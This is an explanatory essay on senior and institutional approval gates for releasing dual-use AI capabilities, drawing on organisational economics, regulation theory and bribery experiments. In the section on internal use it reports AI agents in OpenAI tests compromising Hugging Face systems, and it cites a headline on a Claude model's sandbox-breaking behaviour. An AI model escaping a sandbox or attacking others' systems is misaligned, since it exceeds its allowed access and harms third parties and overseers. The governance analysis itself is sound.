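# Senior and institutional approval before dual-use AI capabilities are released

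## What an approval gate is and what counts as a release

An approval gate is a rule that a named person or body must approve an action before it goes ahead. Several companies that build advanced AI systems now apply such a rule before they release a new model, and some governments want a role in the decision too, because some of what these models can do helps attackers as much as defenders. Approval gates existed before AI. In England and Wales, for example, prosecutors cannot bring certain charges until the Attorney General or the Director of Public Prosecutions consents. It is hard to show that a second, more senior review improves decisions, even though it seems obvious that it should.

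A company whose new model can find software flaws and write exploits, code that uses those flaws to break in, has three options. It can give the model to a few vetted security firms, run a public service with filters that block dangerous requests, or publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it themselves. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a model of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

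This model has a dual-use capability, an ability with legitimate uses that could also help cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that finding a vulnerability is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it. Anthropic's published scheme for the filters on Fable 5, one of its Claude models, sorts requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. Exploit writing falls into "high-risk dual use", along with penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission. Honest and criminal requests in that class differ in who is asking and who authorised the work. A filter that has access only to the request cannot determine either, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the decision about who gets the model at all.

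Inside the company, the team that built the model wants to release it. That team, the proposer, prepares an evidence file containing the tests, the safeguards, the objections and a recommendation. For the flaw-finding model, the file might include how often the exploits work and how long testers needed to get round the filters. The approver, the person or body whose approval the gate requires, learns about the release mostly from this file, written by people who want it approved. Some developers present part of the file as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

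A wrongful approval, one of the two errors an approver can make, lets through a release that the approver should have refused or restricted on the information obtainable at the time. If the testers beat the filters in an afternoon and the approver opens the public service anyway, the approval is wrongful even if no attack ever follows. An approver who never asked for the test is not excused by not knowing the result, because the result was obtainable. But a careful decision that ends badly is not wrongful. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, likewise want reviewers to judge the decision and not its outcome, and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients.

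An approver who copies that surgeon commits wrongful refusals, refusing or delaying releases that should have gone ahead. The victims are harder to identify. If a hospital is broken into through a hole that a model could have helped it close, nobody connects the break-in to the model it never had. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that delay matters too, because there is a limited "defender's window" before strong offensive tools become widely available. OpenAI sells access to such models and so has an interest in making this argument, but others share the worry. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest when the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

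### Forms of release, by what the company can take back

A release is any step that gives new people access to a capability, so the term covers much more than product launches. Release options are usually ranked by openness. The standard scale, from Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), has six levels from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar table. A more useful question for an approver is what the company could still undo a month after release.

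The first stage is internal use, which the company can end the same day by closing its employees' accounts. But it cannot undo what the model does to other people's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between May and July 2026. Those agents were running inside OpenAI, so a gate that covers only release to outsiders would not have applied to them. Outsiders know little about how developers decide on internal use, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that internal rules for this decision may be largely absent.

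Under restricted access, the first of the example company's three options, the company knows each customer by name and can cut any of them off. It can also grant access in stages, as OpenAI is doing. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber will reach all approved customers in OpenAI's tier for advanced security work over the weeks after launch, so problems among the first users could in principle delay access for the rest. Selective access has become the common strategy for the most cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), partly because it lets the companies control a model and still sell it. However, revoking an account does not erase what the customer has already learned, such as a list of unpatched flaws.

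In a public service, filters replace vetting. The company still runs the model on its own computers, so it can monitor use, enforce its policies and revoke access, the three powers that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists in its account of controlled interfaces. It can tighten a filter overnight, or withdraw the service and later restore it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But it cannot recall answers the model has already given. With enough of them, someone can train another model to reproduce part of the capability, a process called distillation. The distilled model would still work after the original was shut down.

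Filters also make it harder to say what counts as a release. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the requests no longer blocked are mostly legitimate. If that claim were wrong, a change of filter settings would have given the public a new capability without a launch to trigger approval. Approvers should therefore treat a loosened filter as a possible release.

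A company can also remove a safeguard for trusted users only. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals models that block less. Under the terms in *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", and by default it retains data to monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. This step is arguably harder to reverse than a public service, because these users can get the exploits that the public filter exists to block, and a leaked exploit keeps working until somebody patches the flaw and everybody installs the patch. On the other hand, the users are few and known, which could make the step easier to reverse. In practice, companies often combine this form with restricted access, as with GPT-6 Cyber.

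Publishing a model's weights is the hardest kind of release to undo. The company can take down its own download page but can do little else. People who have the file can copy, retrain and share it without the developer's knowledge, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. They can also remove the safety features, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that one altered copy can then spread to many users. A corrected version from the developer helps only those who choose to install it.

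### What makes it a gate

Suppose the company's head of security thinks the flaw-finding model is not ready for the public. The effect of her objection depends on the rule she works under.

Under advisory review, the reviewer writes a report, which the chief executive may reject. Most outside evaluators of AI systems are in this position, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They can examine a system and warn about it, but they cannot stop its release. If the reviewer holds a veto, she can stop the release, but the model is released if she is away or reluctant to object. Toyota's assembly lines work this way, since production continues unless a worker pulls a cord to halt it. Under an approval gate, the model is not released until the reviewer approves it.

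British takeover law uses both a gate and a veto. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers in certain sensitive sectors must notify the government before they gain control, and a deal completed without approval is void. Other deals may proceed, but the minister can call one in for review within six months of becoming aware of it, as the law firm Katten explains. The default matters because busy people often do nothing, which under a veto lets through cases that should have been stopped and under a gate causes delay. A takeover gate also has a remedy that a release gate lacks, since a court can treat a sale as void but a download can't be undone.

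An automatic rule is meant to replace the head of security's judgement. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices move past a preset level, so that no one has to make the decision in a panic. The AI equivalent is a capability threshold, a preset level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or requires a higher approver. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards and approvals required. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire, so that crossing it means "do not release". Others use a ladder, on which each level brings further safeguards and a further decision. OpenAI used a ladder when it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it to vetted customers. Even with a tripwire, someone has to decide whether the test results show that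 a model has crossed the threshold, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often leave out the safety margin that would allow for errors in testing.

Finally, the company could launch first and have the head of security review the release afterward, with power to correct or reverse it. She could then judge by what users did instead of by a forecast, so this may well be the better arrangement for a trial with ten vetted firms. It is close to useless for published weights, because she could no longer reverse the release.

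A gate also needs an approver, which can be one senior person or a body with its own procedure. One person can act quickly, and everyone knows afterwards who approved the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a named individual because they think responsibility gets lost in committees. A body can require a quorum and written reasons, include both a cryptographer and a lawyer, and outvote a member who is tired or too close to the product. The two are easy to combine by having a committee examine the file and one person sign. Neither arrangement helps much if the approver's bonus depends on the launch.

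### Why it is hard to find out whether gates work

Counting disasters among releases that did and did not go through a gate would reveal little about whether gates work, because serious disasters are rare and small samples provide little information about rare events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule of thumb from medical research: if *n* patients (more than 30) took a drug and none suffered a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Sixty releases without a catastrophe are thus compatible with a true rate of one catastrophe in 20 releases. Suppose that one ungated release in 200 led to serious harm, and that a gate halved this rate to one in 400. A comparison of 100 releases of each kind would still have a 47% chance of finding no harm in either group.

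Refusals cause a different problem because they leave no outcome to observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court can see whether a released defendant turns up for trial or commits another crime, but it cannot see what a jailed defendant would have done, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to jail them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as data coming from the same decision system that is being evaluated. Some methods partly correct for this, but they work best with many similar cases, which courts have and AI companies lack. If the approver refuses to publish the flaw-finding model's weights, nobody can observe the attacks or the repairs that would have followed. The outcomes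 of approved releases are not fully visible either. Publishing weights is the least reversible form of release, and its harms are the hardest to trace back because the developer can no longer see how the weights are used.

An approval gate also affects what people propose. A team that expects a refusal may add safeguards first, or ask for a restricted trial instead of publishing. In merger control, a 2007 survey of lawyers for the UK's Office of Fair Trading found that for each merger the authorities blocked or modified, companies abandoned or altered about five others, a ratio that an article on VoxEU describes as a lower bound. Lawyers' recollections of their clients' motives are weak evidence. In a later review, the CMA, Britain's competition authority, accepted that precise estimates are difficult but still put deterrence at a multiple of the direct effect. The Centre for Competition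 Policy (2017) observed that a perfect regime would have nothing left to block. A release gate that has never refused anything could therefore be an excellent deterrent, or it could be rubber-stamping, meaning approval without an examination that could have changed the outcome. The number of refusals doesn't show which. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is a better measure but misses proposals that teams quietly dropped.

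Because the direct test is out of reach, we have to rely on several weaker kinds of evidence. We can use theory to work out when a second decision-maker should reduce errors, but not whether a particular company meets those conditions. In experiments, researchers can set problems with known answers and see whether an approver catches the mistakes, though usually with less at stake than in a real release. Routine approvals of software changes and surveillance requests provide many real decisions, but most are unlike the choice to publish a model's weights. Spaceflight, aircraft certification and dual-use biology have stakes closer to those of an AI release. Their histories show in detail how gates fail, but gates that worked attract fewer inquiries. The rule on consent to prosecution can show how lawyers have designed a gate and what it requires of the person who consents. The most direct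 evidence is the conduct of AI companies and governments, but it covers only a few years, and outsiders know about it largely from what the companies choose to publish.

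## When a second decision-maker should reduce errors in theory

An approver added to a release decision can only block releases that the proposer puts forward, and never sees one that the proposer has wrongly dropped. The approver can therefore prevent wrongful approvals and cause wrongful refusals, but cannot cause wrongful approvals or prevent wrongful refusals.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; journal version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz analysed this trade-off with a simple model of two ways to organise people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and forwards the ones it likes to a higher bureau, so a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project alone, and a project that one firm rejects gets another chance at the other. If each bureau or firm independently accepts a given project with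 probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 25% and 75% when *p* = 0.5. The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer projects, both good and bad.

The two arrangements treat a project differently only when it gets one yes and one no. A polyarchy accepts such projects and a hierarchy rejects them, so the hierarchy is better if these projects would, on average, do more harm than good.

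An approval gate turns a single decision-maker into a two-level hierarchy. An industry in which each developer can release on its own is a polyarchy. AI releases often involve both structures. Sah and Stiglitz observe the same of market economies in general, where large firms are organized internally as hierarchies and compete with each other as a polyarchy.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a hypothetical company's teams consider 100 releases, 10 of which are unacceptable, meaning that the company ought to refuse or restrict them. The proposer approves 95% of the acceptable releases and 30% of the unacceptable ones. Without a gate, the company makes 85.5 acceptable releases and 3 wrongful approvals.

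Now add an approver with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the proposer's. Wrongful approvals fall from 3 to 0.9, and acceptable releases fall from 85.5 to 81.2. The gate has prevented 2.1 wrongful approvals at the price of about 4.3 wrongful refusals, so it pays only if

cost of a wrongful approval ÷ cost of a wrongful refusal > 4.3 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 2.

Wrongly releasing weights that would give attackers lasting help could do far more than twice as much harm as wrongly withholding them. For a trial with ten vetted security firms, a wrong approval may well do less than twice as much harm as a wrong refusal, because the company can end the trial and a refusal might keep the firms from fixing real flaws.

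The break-even ratio also depends on how many proposals are bad. If only 1 in 100 is bad and the error rates stay the same, the ratio rises to about 22, because the approver has few bad releases to catch and still refuses 5% of the good ones. If half are bad, it falls to about 0.2. Sah and Stiglitz also find that, with fixed error rates, a hierarchy does relatively worse as the pool of projects improves. A company that sends every small change of filter settings to its chief executive will therefore probably be worse off, unless a bad change would be very damaging.

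Delay makes the gate harder to justify. If the delay to each of the 81.2 surviving releases does 5% as much harm as refusing it would, the break-even ratio in the original example doubles to about 4. The gate also takes up the approver's time. A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), weighs the gains from further evaluation against its costs to find the best size for each kind of organisation.

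### Shared blind spots and relaxed proposers

The approver in this example is useful mainly because their mistakes are independent of the proposer's. Suppose instead that the approver sees only the proposer's summary, which makes acceptable and unacceptable releases both look good, and so passes 98% of the acceptable releases that arrive and 90% of the unacceptable ones. The company now makes 83.8 acceptable releases and 2.7 wrongful approvals. This approver refuses fewer good releases than the independent one, but catches so few bad ones that the break-even ratio rises to 5.7.

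An approver with a good record of catching flaws can still add nothing to the proposer's review. For example, if 7 of the 10 unacceptable releases have flaws that the company's standard tests reveal, and 3 have flaws that those tests always miss, a proposer who runs the tests will drop the 7 and pass the 3. An approver who relies on the same tests would have caught 7 of the 10 if they had gone first, but catches none of the 3 that remain. To catch what the proposer missed, the approver needs different tests, different expertise or access to the model itself.

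The evidence file makes this harder to arrange. In a variant that Sah and Stiglitz discuss, the lower bureau passes on what it observed, and the higher bureau decides using both sets of observations. This gives the higher bureau more information, but communication takes resources and is never perfect. Relying on the file can also lead the approver to miss what the proposer missed. A sensible compromise is for the approver to run or commission at least one test before reading the proposer's conclusions.

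Proposers may also relax when they know that someone will check their work. Sah and Stiglitz derive a similar effect without assuming that anyone is lazy. When bureaus and firms choose their own standards, each bureau in a hierarchy sets a lower bar than a firm in a polyarchy would, because the other bureau also checks the project. Both bureaus want the best result for the whole organisation, and a lower bar lets more good projects reach the higher bureau. But with these lower bars, a hierarchy no longer necessarily rejects more bad projects than a polyarchy.

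Relaxing effort does more harm than lowering the standard for approval, because a careless proposer becomes worse at telling acceptable releases from unacceptable ones. If the proposer in the example passes 60% of the unacceptable releases instead of 30%, six reach the approver. If the approver stops half of those, three are wrongly approved, the same number as before the company had a gate. If the approver also still refuses 5% of the acceptable releases, the company is worse off than before unless the proposer now passes more acceptable ones. Even if the proposer passes all 90, the company ends up with the same 85.5 acceptable releases it started with, plus the cost of the approver. Counting only the three unacceptable releases that the approver stopped would make the gate look like a success. Laboratory tests of paired decisions can show how much real people relax.

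### Formal and real authority

An approver who relies on a summary makes the final decision but has little influence over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends one. His superior can study them too, but this takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts his recommendation, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse, and the subordinate has real authority. An approver with time to understand only one file in five would leave up to four-fifths of decisions to the proposers.

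The superior studies the projects more closely when she has more at stake, when the subordinate's interests differ more from hers and when he has learned less about them. She studies them less when she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and then usually have to approve it. A release approver who first sees the file the day before launch is in much the same position.

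However, closer supervision gives the subordinate less reason to gather information, because the superior overrules him more often. He may also withhold what he already knows. If their interests differ enough, he prefers a poorly informed superior, because an informed one would overrule him. This could happen in an AI company if the product team's bonuses depend on the launch and the approver cares mainly about misuse.

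Aghion and Tirole's main model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, so it omits the danger of a harmful release. They relax this assumption in a footnote, and the result is encouraging for approval gates. If some project would do real damage, even an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules that project out. Similarly, an approver who could not write an exploit can still refuse to release an AI model until the file contains a checkable result, rather than an assurance, on how long the filters held.

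They also consider an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate may act without permission and the superior can stop him later, but only at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when the project is bad enough to justify that loss. Review after the fact works this way. Published weights cannot be recalled, so under this arrangement the proposer would in effect have full authority over their release.

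### Testing until the approver is persuaded

If approval depends on evidence, the proposer has to decide how much to gather. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this with drug regulation in mind. A company pays for tests and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the drug is any good. The regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Everybody sees the results as they come in and updates the probability *q* that the drug is good. The regulator is just willing to approve at a cutoff *q̂*, where

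*q̂* × gain from a good drug = (1 − *q̂*) × loss from a bad drug.

If a bad drug costs nine times what a good one gains, *q̂* is 0.9.

Suppose the company may apply only once, and the regulator must then say yes or no. The company stops testing as soon as *q* reaches 0.9, because more results could only weaken its case. One in ten approved drugs is then bad, and the regulator does no better on average than if it refused every drug, because approving and refusing are equally good at *q* = 0.9. The company achieves this without lying or hiding results, just by choosing when to stop testing.

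A regulator who can ask for more evidence will require a probability higher than 0.9. The company foresees this, so it gives up sooner on drugs with discouraging early results, including some good drugs. Both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a slightly lower standard than it would otherwise require, because the company then keeps testing for longer. For AI releases, this is an argument for settling, before the tests begin, what evidence the approver needs.

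In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator who commits to a standard makes no errors of either kind if tests are free and delay does no harm. Once tests become expensive enough or delay harmful enough, letting the company decide when to stop testing often gives a better total result than letting the regulator demand more. That total is the company's payoff plus the regulator's, so it would include the losses of cyberattack victims only as far as the approver takes them into account, and a company's internal approver might not do so fully.

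The model also assumes that the approver sees every test result, which is often untrue when a developer tests its own system. Li and Xu's *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* models a proposer who tests in private and can misreport the findings. If several results would lead her to propose the project, she has an incentive to report whichever is most likely to win acceptance, so the approver has no reason to believe the details. The best test for her is then a simple pass or fail, and the approver learns only that she proposed the project. A long evidence file would add little unless the approver could check the underlying results.

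Proposers also choose what to submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator can deter the firm from submitting the worst products, but struggles to tell products that just meet its standard from those that just miss it. If AI releases work similarly, an approval requirement is most likely to fail on borderline cases.

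### What a gate inside one firm cannot fix

Even a perfect approval process binds only the company that has it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers decisions that any one of several agents can take for everybody. In one of its examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead. The most optimistic agent decides for all of them, so the action happens too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. Random errors by well-meaning agents are enough to cause it, even without selfishness or a general bias towards action.

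When a single release is enough to cause the harm, a mediocre approval gate at every developer can protect the public better than an excellent gate at only one. If *N* developers each have an independent probability *p* of wrongly releasing a capability, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers and a 5% chance for each, that is about 23%. If one developer adds a gate that stops all of its wrongful releases, the probability falls only to 18.5%. If all five add a gate that stops 70% of them, it falls to about 7%.

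Across companies, correlated errors have the opposite effect from the one they have inside a company. If all five developers make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one wrongly releases is 5%, compared with 23% if their mistakes are independent. Shared tests would therefore weaken each company's gate but also reduce the number of ways the industry could go wrong. The curse also matters less for releases that a company can reverse, though Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing a mistake still wastes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake.

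Vetoes create the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one person's mistake can block a good release. If five people must all approve a release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, they will block about 23% of good releases. Adding more approvers raises that share. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can block a resolution.

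Their remedy is the principle of conformity, under which each agent should become less likely to act alone, or to block alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Agents can do this in three ways. They can share their evidence and talk. They can lower their own estimates, as a careful bidder at an auction does, by considering what it would mean if everyone else were less enthusiastic. Or they can keep their opinions but act on the group's decision, for example by accepting a majority vote. If the five developers above voted, and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly approve about 0.1% of the time.

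Such a vote would need companies to accept their rivals' judgement about their own products, which no company's internal rules can bring about. National law could bind all the developers in a country, but Bostrom and colleagues note that this would move the curse from companies to countries, since the country that judges the action most favourably could still allow it. It is also unclear who should vote. Giving a vote only to those able to act would exclude anyone who never developed the ability because they judged the project a bad idea. For AI, that would leave out organisations that chose not to build dangerous models and the people a release might harm.

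Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection to the principle, which is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

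An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes this last point further. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the wish to fit in already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress for little benefit. It does accept that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, and says that people there should argue from specific harms. A commenter objects that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good. This is a serious problem for applying the principle to AI companies, which also compete for customers. A company that releases a model for the revenue is not making an honest mistake, and advice to be more modest about its estimates would not stop it.

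Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters everywhere, because institutions often catch individual mistakes later. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since many later stages of testing exist to find such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, weak regulation and new technologies, and in 2016 he named future AI as a case that combines all three. By his reasoning, a developer could worry less about a restricted trial, where others can still catch a mistake, than about publishing the weights of a model that writes working exploits.

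## Experiments on paired decisions and prior approval

Economists have mainly used bribery games to test the four-eyes principle, the rule that two people must agree before an action goes ahead. Organisations use the rule to guard against corruption because they expect two officials to be harder to bribe than one. The same reasoning applies to Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which two independent acceptances are less likely than one.

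### Bribery games

The experiments build on a game by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in which one player can pay another for a favour that leaves outsiders worse off. Experimenters test the four-eyes principle by replacing one player with a pair who must agree.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants in Munich play a bribery game for real money. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money could do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders (other participants or, in some sessions, a medical charity). The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned corruption.

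In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for one minute. After that, a single objection stopped the deal, so either official could have blocked any bribe.

With one official, 25% of the possible deals went through. If two officials had each been equally willing and had decided independently, about 6% would have gone through. But pairs let through 47% when each official received a full bribe, and 42% when they had to share one. Bribers offered about 16% more when the officials had to share than when each received a full bribe.

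The officials' first choices help explain this result. When each received a full bribe, both favoured the deal from the start in about 24% of cases, close to the rate for officials deciding alone. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and nearly three-quarters of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, even though the reluctant official could have vetoed it. In the chat, officials argued mostly that cooperating now would bring more bribes later, and only 12% of their statements mentioned the harm to others. But the chat may not be what changed their minds, since some officials could have given way as soon as they saw their partner's choice. Schikora did not run a version without the chat.

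Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got a different result. They paired the bribers, who both had to agree to pay and could not talk to each other. Requiring both to agree made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A pair of bribers is more like a company that needs two signatures to submit a proposal than like a pair of approvers, so the two experiments differ in which side was paired as well as in whether the pair could talk.

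Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested the effect of direct communication in a student project at the University of Passau with 177 participants. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the deal went through only if both accepted. Some pairs decided separately, while others could chat for 30 seconds first. Everyone played five rounds with new partners each time.

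Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe (50% without chat, 52% with it), but it made the two officials much more likely to make the same choice. Without chat, both officials accepted in 25% of cases, exactly the rate expected from independent decisions. With chat, both accepted in 41%. Joint refusals also rose, from 25% to 38%, and disagreements fell from half of all cases to about a fifth. Since any disagreement blocks the bribe, fewer disagreements meant less protection. Thirty seconds of conversation were enough to correlate the two decisions, and theory predicts that a second decision-maker adds little when decisions are correlated.

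Horten's experiment alone is weak evidence. Participants received snacks instead of their winnings, and firms offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat. Both officials accepted in 22% of the cases where a firm could have offered a bribe when they could chat, and in 17% when they could not. Even if every decision were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time.

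*Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption* (Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues, 2023) reports a stronger test of the same idea, in two online experiments with 421 and 766 participants. Two players reported dice rolls over ten rounds and could earn money when their numbers matched. Honest players would match 1.7 times on average. In the first experiment, people playing alone reported 3.3 matches, pairs who could not talk reported 4.5, and pairs who could talk reported 6.1. In the second, pairs who could chat only about set topics unrelated to the game still reported more matches than silent pairs, 4.4 against 3.4, so even small talk seems to make people more willing to cheat together. However, neither player had the job of checking the other.

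Communication therefore probably explains part of the difference between the two bribery results, but not all of it. In Horten's experiment, pairs who chatted still accepted fewer bribes (41%) than individual officials were willing to take (52%). Schikora's pairs accepted far more than officials deciding alone, so something besides communication must have contributed to the increase. Repeated play cannot be enough, because it reduced bribes in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game. A plausible explanation is that Schikora's experiment combined talk with a lasting relationship, which gave officials future bribes to discuss. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies these conditions one at a time and includes officials who decide alone.

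What the briber knows also matters. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two officials did reduce corruption, because it created more uncertainty, but the benefit disappeared when the briber could use a go-between who knew the lowest bribe an official would take. A product manager who privately learned the least that each approver would accept could do something similar. This need not contradict Henry and Ottaviani's case for fixing the standard of evidence in advance, because a team must at least produce the evidence to meet a published standard. Learning an approver's private minimum may only tell the team whom to press.

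The games are relevant to AI companies mainly where the proposer and the approver both gain from a launch. The two talk often and will work together again, and the people harmed by a wrongful approval have no part in the decision. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) found less brazen lying in the dice game when the two players' payoffs were not aligned, which supports keeping the approver's pay separate from the launch. The first choices in Schikora's experiment suggest also having the approver record a provisional verdict before discussing the release with the proposer. She could still change it, but would have to explain why.

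These results apply only to a limited extent, even to collusion. Experimenters assigned the partners, but a dishonest bank cashier must first find a colleague willing to help, as Angelovski and colleagues (2024) point out. The participants were also anonymous, so they had no reputation to lose.

More importantly, the games did not test technical judgement. Players could see which choice harmed outsiders and only had to decide whether to make it for money, whereas an approver reading an evidence file often doesn't know whether the release is dangerous. None of these experiments included a hidden flaw for the second person to find, so they cannot show how often a second reader would catch one, or how much less carefully the first would work knowing that someone else would check. Conversation could even help on a technical question, because people who know different things can correct each other.

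### Having to justify a decision

The officials in these games never had to explain themselves to anyone outside the game, whereas a release approver may have to answer to a board, a regulator or the public. Accountability, which psychologists define as the expectation of having to justify oneself, does not always improve judgement.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, care about how people reached it rather than how things turned out, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

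An experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) shows what happens when some of these conditions aren't met. Participants gave their opinions on controversial political issues. Those who expected to justify themselves to someone whose politics they knew moved towards that person's views, while those who didn't know the listener's politics thought about the issues in a more balanced way. Participants who had committed themselves before thinking about their reasons mostly defended what they had said.

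All three reactions could occur in a release decision. A proposer who knows that the chief executive wants to launch has a reason to write a file that favors launching. An approver who has already backed a model in a staff meeting is likely to look for reasons she was right. A company could avoid both problems by telling the approver, before testing starts, that an informed panel will question her reasoning and that the panel has taken no position on the model.

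Accountability can also make some mistakes worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to irrelevant information, which weakened the effect of the relevant facts. Similarly, an approver who is anxious to show that she considered everything could give too little weight to the relevant findings in a long evidence file if it also contains pages of reassuring but uninformative results. Accountability doesn't supply missing knowledge either, such as how to tell a working exploit from a broken one.

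Later research questions whether an audience should always judge reasoning instead of results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different forms of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. The methods group shared knowledge more effectively, and forecasters held accountable for both kept some of each benefit.

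Release approvers often never find out whether they were right, unlike forecasters in a tournament, who soon do. For most releases, a board can therefore judge only the approver's reasoning. When results arrive quickly, such as how long outside testers took to get past a filter, the board could also judge the approver's predictions.

### Restricted antibiotics

Hospitals have tried prior approval on decisions that require technical judgement. Heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so some hospitals require doctors to get an expert's approval before giving the first dose of certain antibiotics, a rule called preauthorisation. An expert who wrongly approves a drug adds to resistance, which mostly harms other patients, and one who wrongly refuses it leaves a sick patient without the right drug.

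The main alternative to preauthorisation is to let the doctor prescribe and have an expert review the treatment a few days later. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, set out to compare the two in four North Carolina hospitals but could not test strict preauthorisation. Hospital leaders believed that doctors did not want restrictions, and the hospitals were unwilling to adopt the rule without infectious-disease specialists constantly available. The trial therefore shows that these hospitals would not accept strict preauthorisation, but it does not show how well the rule would have worked.

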